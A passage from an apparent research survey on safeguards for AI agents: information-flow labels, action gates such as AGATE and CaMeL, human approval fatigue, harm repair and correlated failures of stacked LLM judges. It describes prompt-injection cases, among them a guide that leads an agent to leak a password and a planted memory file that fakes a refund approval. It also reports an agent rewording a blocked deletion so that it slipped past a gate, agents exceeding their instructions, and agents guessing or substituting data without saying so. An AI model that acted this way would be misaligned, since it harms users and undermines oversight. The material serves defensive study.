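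The specification protects the user because Bob isn't on the appointment's list of attendees, whether or not the system recognises that the appointment is sensitive. The same rule would cover a job interview or a surprise party. An LLM judge, by contrast, would have to infer from the title that the user wouldn't want Bob to know.

Read strictly, however, the specification blocks too much. The agent chose three o'clock because the user was busy at noon, so the meeting's new time is derived from the private appointment, and the agent could not tell Bob when to come. Someone has to release that one fact, a step security researchers call declassification. Doshi and colleagues let users confirm privacy labels, so the software could treat the user's "Yes, sure" as releasing the new time and nothing else.

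A cruder rule would block all email after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a conflict, so the rule could stop it from announcing any change. More practical options are to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or to use an approved template.

The "require" rule has a different weakness, because a gate can stop an action but can't make the agent take one. Ray proves that no gate of this kind can guarantee that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. Once the payment has gone out, the gate can't retract it, and blocking it in advance would also block runs where the confirmation would have followed. A gate could refuse all other actions until the calendar agent has emailed Bob, but if the agent stops, Bob never hears about the change. A programmer could avoid this by having the calendar software send the notices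 itself.

Doshi and colleagues checked their approach in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Their model contained tools, execution steps and messages with labels for confidentiality and integrity. Alloy's analyser examined every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that sent private data out in an external email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and harmless sequences, such as rescheduling an event and notifying the participants, were still possible.

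That result covers the modelled tools and sequences within the length limit, and it assumes the labels are correct. Doshi and colleagues did not test a deployed system, and the program that would intercept a working agent's actions was still only planned, so the study can't show how often the rules would stop a real leak or block a useful message.

### Rules for the hotel chain

For the hotel company, the losses include hurting a guest and burying urgent news during a flood. Five rules address them.

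| Rule | Harm it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The original post travels with its label, and nothing is published without it | Replies drafted from a bare "positive" | A tactless reply drafted with the full post in view |
| No promotional reply to a post labelled as mentioning death or illness | The cheerful reply to the bereaved guest | Grief that the labelling step doesn't recognise |
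| No reply without a verified date and source, and none to the company's own accounts | The loop of replies to replies, and thanks for a years-old post | The sarcastic post about the cockroach |
| No publication until the labelling step has read the post's current version | A reply to a guest who has since added bad news | Bad news added after the reply |
| At most 100 replies an hour across all runs | Most of the replies on the night of the flood | The first 100 each hour |

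Three of these need no judgement. The platform's records supply the author, the date and the time of the last edit, and a counter supplies the volume. At 1,000 posts a day, the company handles about 42 an hour on average, so the cap would rarely matter on ordinary days. During five hours of flooding, it would limit several thousand replies to 500. That is still too many for relatives looking for missing people, but the cap gives someone time to switch the chain off.

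The rule about death and illness is exact, but it relies on a label that can be wrong. A word list would miss some posts, as the ban on "died" did, and a language model would also mislabel some. The label still helps, because the model makes one narrow judgement with the full post available, and no later step can drop the result. If the label is uncertain, the company can withhold the reply and lose only one thank-you.

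Suppose another guest writes, "Room 12 was his favourite. Thank you for letting me sit there one last time." The post mentions neither death nor illness, so even a correct answer to the labelling question would let the cheerful reply through. A label covers only what someone thought to ask beforehand, so the original text has to be passed along with it for a judge to read at the last checkpoint.

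### How much fixed rules can cover

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers later examined 126 requirements for an airline service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that fixed rules could enforce 93 of them (74%). For 88 of the 93, a simple measure was enough, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

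Only five requirements needed ordering or information-flow rules. All five came from the medical list, the only one the researchers had built partly with STPA. The low count doesn't show that harm at hand-offs is rare, because a list of requirements about single actions seldom needs a rule about sequences.

That exercise also showed how much work hazard analysis can take. An automated STPA tool produced 5,138 candidate requirements for the medical assistant. The researchers sampled 4% of them and had a model condense the sample, which eventually left 38. Companies can't safely discard requirements at random, so someone would have to sort through the rest.

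The requirements that fixed rules couldn't enforce were about tone, common sense, made-up information and the order of topics in a conversation. The reply to the bereaved guest fails on tone and common sense, so the hotel company can only write an approximate rule against it.

Where rules do apply, they can be much more dependable than instructions. Agents given the requirements only in their prompts broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. The rules made these violations impossible without reducing the share of tasks completed. That share rose from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant, although some of the smaller increases elsewhere could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that completion didn't fall because a blocked agent gets an explanation and can try a safer way.

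### AGATE

Doshi and colleagues left enforcement to future work, but other researchers have built working gates. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks who authorised an action and where its data came from. In one example, an agent reads a maintenance guide with instructions to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into an internet address record. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but the value is really a server's password, and whoever controls the address can read it.

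AGATE keeps fingerprints of 12-character stretches of text from everything it observes the agent reading. When the agent tries to send something across a protected boundary, AGATE looks for matching stretches in it and decides, without using a language model, whether data from their source may go to that destination.

AGATE authorises actions based on the operator's settings and on approvals that the software running the agent has recorded. Each approval covers one exact action and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. The operator can also limit amounts. Text in a document cannot create an approval. In one test, a planted memory file contained a claim that the user had approved refunds indefinitely, and AGATE blocked the refund because it had no record of that approval.

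Zhang and colleagues give no overall detection rate. In 12 scenarios involving business tools such as refunds and messaging, AGATE denied 28 actions when the operator allowed a broad list of 22 tools, 21 actions when each scenario had its own minimal list, and 19 actions when the list was empty. An agent that keeps trying can be denied several times, so these counts don't show how many attacks AGATE prevented.

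In an earlier comparison, actions with the tool and recipient named in the attack occurred in 2 of the 12 scenarios where AGATE could block them, and in all 12 where it could only record them. The comparison is less favourable than it looks because the two settings used different agent software. One of the two matching actions in the blocking setting was a legitimate message.

The other match was a real bypass. AGATE refused a request to permanently delete a mailbox because the request contained text from an untrusted source. After the agent reworded the request, the text no longer matched, and the request reached a simulated tool. Matching text would not help the hotel company much either, because the label "positive" shares no 12-character stretch with the guest's post. The company has to explicitly attach the post's origin to the label.

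False alarms were common. AGATE issued eight denials across 6 of the 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five stopped legitimate reuse of text, two came from confusing files by their names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. The study doesn't report how many of these tasks failed as a result.

It doesn't measure the delay to a working agent either. Software replayed 5,033 recorded events in 0.24 seconds, but offline. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a rough idea of the delay from a different gate, built for cloud infrastructure, which added a median of 12.4 milliseconds. StepGuard's checks took about 0.6 seconds each, nearly 50 times as long, though on different tasks.

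### Wrong labels and labels that spread

A rule that relies on a label can fail when the label is wrong. In the United case, a rule that only required a recent date would have let the old, misdated article pass. A more useful label would also record whether the date came from the publisher's archive or from the top of a web page. For this to work, all four organisations would have had to preserve the label.

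Someone also has to supply the labels. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool come with labels stating what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its outputs are verified. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but labels on outside suppliers' tools would need certification or some other proof. *SafeFlow* (2026) keeps the task manageable with seven default labels and doesn't accept a model's explanation as grounds for removing one.

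Even correct labels can spread until they are useless. Once an agent has read something private, a cautious system treats everything that agent later writes as private. The same rule then applies to every agent that receives its output. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end state, in which every piece of data has every label.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep without a language model. Their tasks had 20 actions, some of which introduced sensitive data. They counted the share of actions that a rule might block because the action introduced a sensitive label or took place under one. With five working agents and four sensitive actions, passing everything through a central agent raised that share by about five percentage points over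 the ideal layout, because the central agent picked up every label it relayed.

Direct links between all agents avoided this increase but are harder to supervise, because five agents need 10 links and 20 agents need 190. Direct links also spread false claims quickly in Xie and colleagues' experiments, where agents broadcast to each other. In the simulation, agents sent data only to those that needed it, so a company that adds links should restrict what agents send over them. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. Even the ideal layout left useful work at risk, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need safe ways to remove labels.

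Some labels spread unnecessarily because a model doesn't always use all its input. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sightline* that 12% to 14% of the inputs that programs inserted into prompts had no effect on the output. Their tool reads the model's attention, the internal weights that set how much it uses each part of a text, and drops the labels of inputs that appear unused. When set to miss about 1% of real flows, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model.

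The drawback is that this replaces a guarantee with a probability. If a label has to pass through ten such steps and misses are independent, it has about a 10% chance of getting lost. *Sightline* also wouldn't solve the calendar agent's problem, because the meeting's new time does depend on the private appointment, so someone still has to decide whether Bob may know the new time.

### When agents call other agents

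CaMeL is a design that protects a single agent from instructions hidden in the material it reads. One language model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that sets which actions the agent may take and under what conditions. A second model processes untrusted text but can't use tools. Software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. A malicious sentence in a document can therefore affect a summary, but can't add an action to the plan.

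Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show that this guarantee can lapse when agents call one another. They gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked the first to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. That agent got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

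The first two agents treated the planted text as untrusted, and their plans didn't change. But the first agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent without the "untrusted" label. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

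Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general in systems where agents call others as tools. If an agent that reads untrusted data can call another agent, some request will lead it to put that data in the instructions it gives that agent. If another agent calls it, it can return the data, and the caller can use the data in its next instruction. In either case, untrusted data can shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can carry out ordinary combinations of requests, and it shows only that the failure is possible, not that it is frequent.

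In tests across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. All the remaining successes happened because a label was lost between agents. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, allowed no successful attacks in 949 attempts per model. It splits each request into an instruction and a separate set of values. The instruction, such as "Send the recipient the provided content", may not contain anything a tool returned. The values keep their labels, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads them.

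These protections can make agents less useful. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Hong and colleagues' rules did not have this effect, probably because they only check each action as it comes up. A CaMeL agent has to write its plan before it reads any data, so it can't add a step when the data show that one is needed.

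The proof of Multi-CaMeL's protection covers only agents arranged in a strict hierarchy. The software can also miss cases where untrusted data affect a value indirectly, by determining which part of the program runs.

Tracking a value's origin also doesn't show that it is the value someone asked for. In several of the maintenance runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The calling agent had written its program in advance, so it could carry on with the wrong figures, with no attacker involved. A rule like the hotel company's requirement for a verified date and source could catch this. The agent would have to return the machine and period along with the figures, and the software would compare both with the request before the next step used the figures.

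## Human approval, delay and undo

Fixed rules can't settle whether a reply is tactful, so companies often leave that judgement to a person who approves or rejects what the agent proposes. The company can measure that person's miss rate and false alarm rate, as it can for any other check.

### What an approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

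The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer catches harmful requests, because most of an agent's requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which a careful user would refuse. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average misses about 29 of the 30 harmful ones, a miss rate of 97%.

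Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its permission requests. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe one because she prefers another approach. Once she has accepted a plan, most of the commands that carry it out should be fine. A less ambiguous figure is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, so the human checkpoint catches nothing in those sessions.

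### How often people catch a bad request

Measuring a reviewer's miss rate requires planting bad requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

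The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing wasn't random, testers who click quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts.

The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic published the results when it made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier article. It reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, and it conceded that people who carefully review every action may lose protection by switching to the classifier.

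People did much better in a study of everyday tasks such as email and shopping. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who had to approve or refuse each action individually blocked about 60% of those 7. Bad requests were much more common here than for Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. That may partly explain the better result, since reviewers who rarely meet a bad request have less reason to expect one, but the studies also differ in many other ways.

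Asking less often did not help by itself. Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. This cut the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead when asked about them.

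Reviewers also have trouble telling when they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault passed the automatic checks, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence, because participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 on those where they didn't.

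A visible failure may restore people's attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Field data show a slower change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code by human authors in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

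Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because people who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. However, reviewers mostly comment on what they want changed, so if the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were just as attentive. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality.

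Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some of its actions without a close look. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent can delete data or read a password while it works without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a company can't rely on code review to make up for a hasty approval.

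### What the reviewer has to see

Suppose the hotel company asks an employee to approve every reply before publication. If her screen shows "So glad you enjoyed your stay!" under the guest's post about her father's death, she will see the problem at once. But she has no reason to reject the reply if she sees it on its own, however attentive she is. The newsletter reporter in the United Airlines case lacked context in the same way, having seen the article without its original date.

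Many approval prompts don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown them a command but not its effect on their files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in that script to run.

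Automatic reviewers can lack the same information by design. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the results of earlier actions, because an attacker could plant instructions there. This makes sense for a programming agent. In the hotel example, however, the guest's post is the result of an earlier action, so a classifier built this way would judge the cheerful reply without the post that makes it cruel.

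Reviewers can also miss errors when they are shown every step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions by browsing the web and normally lists each step with explanations and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and guessed it. Only half the participants whose agent guessed the price noticed.

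The researchers then tried shorter displays. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The test had only twelve participants and used different tasks for each display. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. In a composition failure every step is reasonable, so a list of completed steps could reassure a reviewer who should be suspicious.

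A list of assumptions is also only a partial remedy. In a final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added it to the full display, and twelve new participants found errors faster. But their accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%, and their average confidence in answers they wrongly accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The display may have contributed to this by putting a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met.

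For the hotel company, the screen should show the guest's full post with the reply directly beneath it, as the public would see them. A line such as "This reply assumes that the guest enjoyed her stay" would direct the employee to the weak point. The screen should leave out the label "positive" and its score of 0.97, because they are correct and would only encourage the employee to agree. It should also show how many replies are waiting, since on the night of the flood each post and reply would look fine as a pair.

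### Which actions should wait

An employee who has to approve 1,000 replies a day will soon stop reading them, so the company needs to decide which ones she should review. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes three criteria for how closely to monitor an agent while it works: stakes (how serious a failure could be), reversibility (how easily someone can correct it) and affordances (what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memories between sessions).

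OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, depending on whether it can change anything, whether the change can be undone, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can make the agent pause for a check or ask a person. OpenAI also recommends handing over to a person when an agent exceeds a set number of failed attempts.

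A public thank-you is hard to classify. Partnership on AI classes creating user-facing content, such as websites, as low stakes but sending communications as irreversible. It also counts tasks that affect a person's wellbeing as high stakes, which fits the reply to the bereaved guest. Every reply goes through the same publishing tool, so the company has to rate each one together with the post it answers.

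| Action | Stakes | Can the company undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect posts, classify them and draft replies | Low | Yes, nobody outside has seen anything | Runs freely |
| Hide a published reply | Low | Yes, it can show the reply again | Runs freely |
| Publish an ordinary thank-you | Usually low | Not once somebody has read it | Waits an hour in a queue |
| Answer a post that may mention death or illness | High for the guest | Not once she has read it | Needs approval |
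| Refund part of a bill | Depends on the amount | Only if the guest or the bank cooperates | Waits in the queue up to $50, needs approval above that |
| Raise the hourly limit on replies | High, because it affects every later reply | The setting, but not the replies | Needs approval |

Hiding a reply runs freely because a mistaken removal costs little, while waiting for permission would leave a hurtful reply in public.

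Suppose three of the 1,000 daily replies would hurt a grieving guest. If the employee reviews all 1,000 and catches 5% of the bad ones, the rate among Anthropic's testers after many prompts, she stops about one a week. If the labelling step instead sends her only 20 posts a day, including the ones behind two of the bad replies, and she catches 17%, the testers' early rate, she stops about one every three days, although the third bad reply never reaches her. Her own rate could be much higher with the post in view, but the company would have to plant test cases to measure it.

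Like any local check, a rating for a single tool can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. In the company with two agents, reading customer records and sending email might each be rated medium, but together they make a leak possible. The hotel chain has a fixed order of steps, so its engineers can rate the combinations in advance. An agent that picks its own tools needs a rule or a trajectory check that can raise the rating as the agent works. For example, the rating for sending email could rise from medium to high once the agent has opened a customer's record.

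Where approvals are placed also affects how much work people have to repeat. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to put checks in a long task to minimise the total time spent checking, finding errors, correcting them and redoing the work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. But saving time is the wrong goal for an action that nobody can redo, so a check before one may be worthwhile even if it makes the task slower.

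*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Before a company lets an action run without approval, it would be safer to have someone with enough time review a random sample of the actions people approved.

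### What a delay makes possible

A waiting period helps only if someone or something can use the time. In the hotel chain, an hour's delay gives the guest time to add to her post before the chain reads it a last time. It also gives a slower model time to compare the post with the reply, and an employee time to notice on the night of the flood that the queue has grown from 40 replies to 900.

In OpenAI's software kit for agents, guardrails run at the same time as the agent by default and raise an alarm if they find a violation. This saves time, but a fast agent could publish a reply before the alarm. A queue prevents this by holding the reply until the guardrails have finished.

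Saving a draft also delays an action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins wherever the task permits. If an agent moves files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them permanently, the owner has days to object, rather than only the moment when the agent asks for approval.

### Repairing harm

Some harm will get past every check, and most safety research doesn't cover what to do afterwards. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. They first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare plans for repairing harm an agent had caused. From the participants' reasons, the researchers identified eight qualities of a good plan, including speed, focus, thoroughness, avoiding new harm, and clear communication with those affected. They then collected 1,130 comparisons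 between pairs of plans.

People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough or long-term ones. Their priorities varied with context, and in scenarios about mental health support they gave more weight to communication and respect for the affected person's choices. Two people who judged the same pair of repairs often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agent trained on the average preference will therefore often choose a repair that a particular person would not have chosen.

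Li and colleagues used the comparisons to train a small model to pick the best of ten repair plans written by an agent. They tested it on 50 tasks in which the agent started from a harmful state, such as a lost file or a malicious program. Human judges compared complete repairs, and the results imply that they would prefer the trained model's choice to the unaided agent's 67% of the time. This figure doesn't show how often the repairs removed the harm. The method also assumes that something has already detected the harm, which is often the hardest part of handling a composition failure.

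In one of the tasks, an agent has posted a file with sensitive employee data, including salaries, in a company-wide chat channel instead of a private one. To fix this, it deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team can open the file, shares it in the right channel and tells the people concerned. These steps are sensible, but deleting the message only keeps it from people who haven't seen it yet. Colleagues who have already read the salaries still know them, and any copies they made still exist.

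The same is true of the reply to the bereaved guest. If she read it within minutes, removing it keeps her from seeing it again and others from reading it, but she still knows how the company answered her. Beyond that, the company can only apologise, preferably through a person, since an automatic message caused the hurt. Similarly, United's correction came too late for the shareholders who had already sold.

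### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Restoring an agent to a saved state would have been enough in only about a third of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. When an agent acts on the outside world, a restore can also cause new harm:

1. The program saves the agent's state, which includes an unpaid invoice.
2. The agent pays the invoice, and the bank transfers the money.
3. The program crashes before it saves the agent's new state.
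4. An operator restores the saved state, in which the invoice is still unpaid.
5. The agent pays it again.

Recording the payment before sending it creates the opposite risk. If the agent crashes between the two steps, the restored agent finds the payment recorded and skips the unpaid invoice. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that neither order solves this, because the agent's records and the bank's can always disagree at the moment of the crash.

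The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number and have the bank ignore any number it has already processed. Ordinary software should create and store the number before the payment, because a language model may generate a different one after a restore, and the bank would then treat the request as a new payment. When the outcome is unclear, Wang and colleagues favour asking the bank what happened and treating the payment as uncertain until it answers, since retrying without checking can create a duplicate.

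These protections are not standard. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found none that guarantees an action takes effect exactly once. Google warns in its framework's documentation that rewinding an agent can't undo its effects on outside systems. Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also revive a permission it has already used, so the operator has to keep the record of used approvals outside the restored state.

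### Delay or repair

A delay costs a little on every action, while a repair costs more but only when something has gone wrong. Let c be the cost of holding one reply, including the reviewer's time, h the share of replies that would do harm, and k the share of those that someone stops during the delay. Let R be the cost of a harmful reply that gets out, counting both the repair and the harm that the repair can't remove. The delay is worthwhile if

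c < hkR

If three replies in 1,000 are harmful, half of those are stopped in time, and R is $200, holding a reply is worth up to 30 cents. Sending a thank-you an hour late probably costs the company less than that. If nobody looks at the queue and no further check runs, k is zero and the delay is a waste. When a repair is cheap and nearly complete, as when an agent files a document in the wrong folder, R is small and it makes sense to act first and correct mistakes later.

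Urgent messages raise c instead. During the flood, the hotels should announce at once which entrances are open, even if someone has to correct a mistake ten minutes later.

The company still needs a repair plan for the harmful replies that the delay doesn't stop. Li and colleagues warn that the ability to repair harm could tempt developers to spend less on preventing it. The hotel's plan can be short: the software hides the reply as soon as anyone reports it, the chain stops answering that guest, and an employee who has read her post writes to her.

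## Whether stacked safeguards fail independently

The hotel company now has fixed rules, an LLM judge and an employee who reviews the sensitive cases between a draft and its publication. People usually justify stacking safeguards like these by multiplying their miss rates. By this reasoning, two layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions should together miss only 1%.

Stacking safeguards works only if they fail independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss a harmful action that got past the first than to miss any other harmful action. Dung and Mai (2025) show how much this matters in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they would all fail together 10% of the time.

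Most pairs of layers fall somewhere between these extremes. Let p₁ and p₂ be two layers' miss rates and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of harmful cases that both layers miss as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The usual argument keeps the first term and ignores the second.

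### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the argument on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. The stack had a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four LLM judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Every layer judged every action separately, so Yang could count the harmful actions that got past both layers in any pair.

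| Pair | Each layer's miss rate | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Opus alone missed 59 harmful actions. Adding Haiku as a second judge still helped, cutting that to 29. Adding the rule layer instead cut it to 7, even though the rule layer was less accurate than Haiku. With these figures, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between Opus's and Haiku's misses, and about zero between Opus's and the rule layer's.

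Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap in what they missed. When Yang added a DeepSeek model, its misses overlapped with those of GPT-5.5 and the Claude models about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with one another.

Larger panels have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLM judges on text classification. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%). Independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes.

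### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers. If n independent layers each miss a share g, together they miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the measured joint miss rate P and solving for n gives

n = ln P / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂).

For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119. The measured P is 0.0125, so n = −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.1, which means the pair is worth about two independent layers. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so n = −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3. All four judges together are worth fewer than two independent layers.

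The measure can overstate the value of a weak layer. Yang also tested a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. A pair made up of this blocklist and a judge that misses 10.5% would score about 1.87 even if the blocklist caught nothing the judge missed. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score for each pair, ln(the smaller miss rate) / ln g. For the two pairs in the table, that minimum is close to 1.

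The rule layer's score of 2.1 is less certain than it looks because it rests on seven joint misses, and the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 2.5. Yang found no sign of correlation, but a formal test could not establish independence. The rule layer also comes from Yang's own project. Its developers had tuned it on 300 of the actions and added rules after seeing it fail on some of another 630.

The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions among the remaining 189, many of which involved cloud services that the rules did not cover. Yang also ran the layers on 558 risky scripts collected by another team. Every layer missed most of them, and the rule layer's misses overlapped with the judges' about halfway between not at all and completely. The judges' misses overlapped more with one another, so the general pattern held, but a company cannot assume that multiplying the miss rates of its own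 rules and judge will accurately predict how often both miss the same action.

### What an extra layer adds

A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. Yang took each of the four possible trios of judges, added one more layer, and counted the harmful actions that the trio had missed and the new layer caught. The totals below add up all four trios, so the same action can count more than once. They also depend on whether sending an action to a person for review counts as a catch.

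| Added layer | Miss rate alone | Extra catches, if review is a miss | Extra catches, if review is a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 | 21 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

(The miss rates in this table count review as a miss.)

How much a layer adds to a stack depends on which harmful actions it catches, and its miss rate doesn't show that. The rule layer and the fourth judge were about equally accurate, but the rule layer added far more under the stricter count. The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but added nothing to the stack, because the judges already caught those actions. The crude blocklist missed six out of seven harmful actions, yet it caught a few that a trio of judges had missed.

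Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether harmful actions sent to review counted as caught, and in all five, counting them as caught favoured GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to review, while no other layer sent more than 17. Its miss rate was 9.8% if those reviews count as misses and 1.4% if they count as catches, which made it look like the best judge by far.

The right count depends on what happens after the escalation, and Yang had no data on human reviewers. If reviewers refused only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, they would stop about 6 of the 47, and GPT-5.5's miss rate would be about 8.7%. People may look harder at an action that a model has flagged, so the true miss rate could be lower. If nobody reads the queue and the software eventually lets the actions proceed, the stricter count is the right one.

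### Hard cases and similar designs

Two layers can fail together because they work alike or because some cases are hard. Suppose a fifth of harmful actions are hard to recognise. Each of two judges catches all the easy ones and misses half of the hard ones, and their errors on the hard ones are independent. Each judge then misses 10% of harmful actions, and 5% get past both (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all harmful actions. Yang measured almost exactly this for Haiku and Opus, but the judges in the example share no design flaw.

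To separate the two causes, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers got it wrong. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the score and how reviews were counted. The rest may come from similar design or from kinds of difficulty that the score didn't measure. Yang also found that disguised commands fooled two judges at once less often than other harmful actions did.

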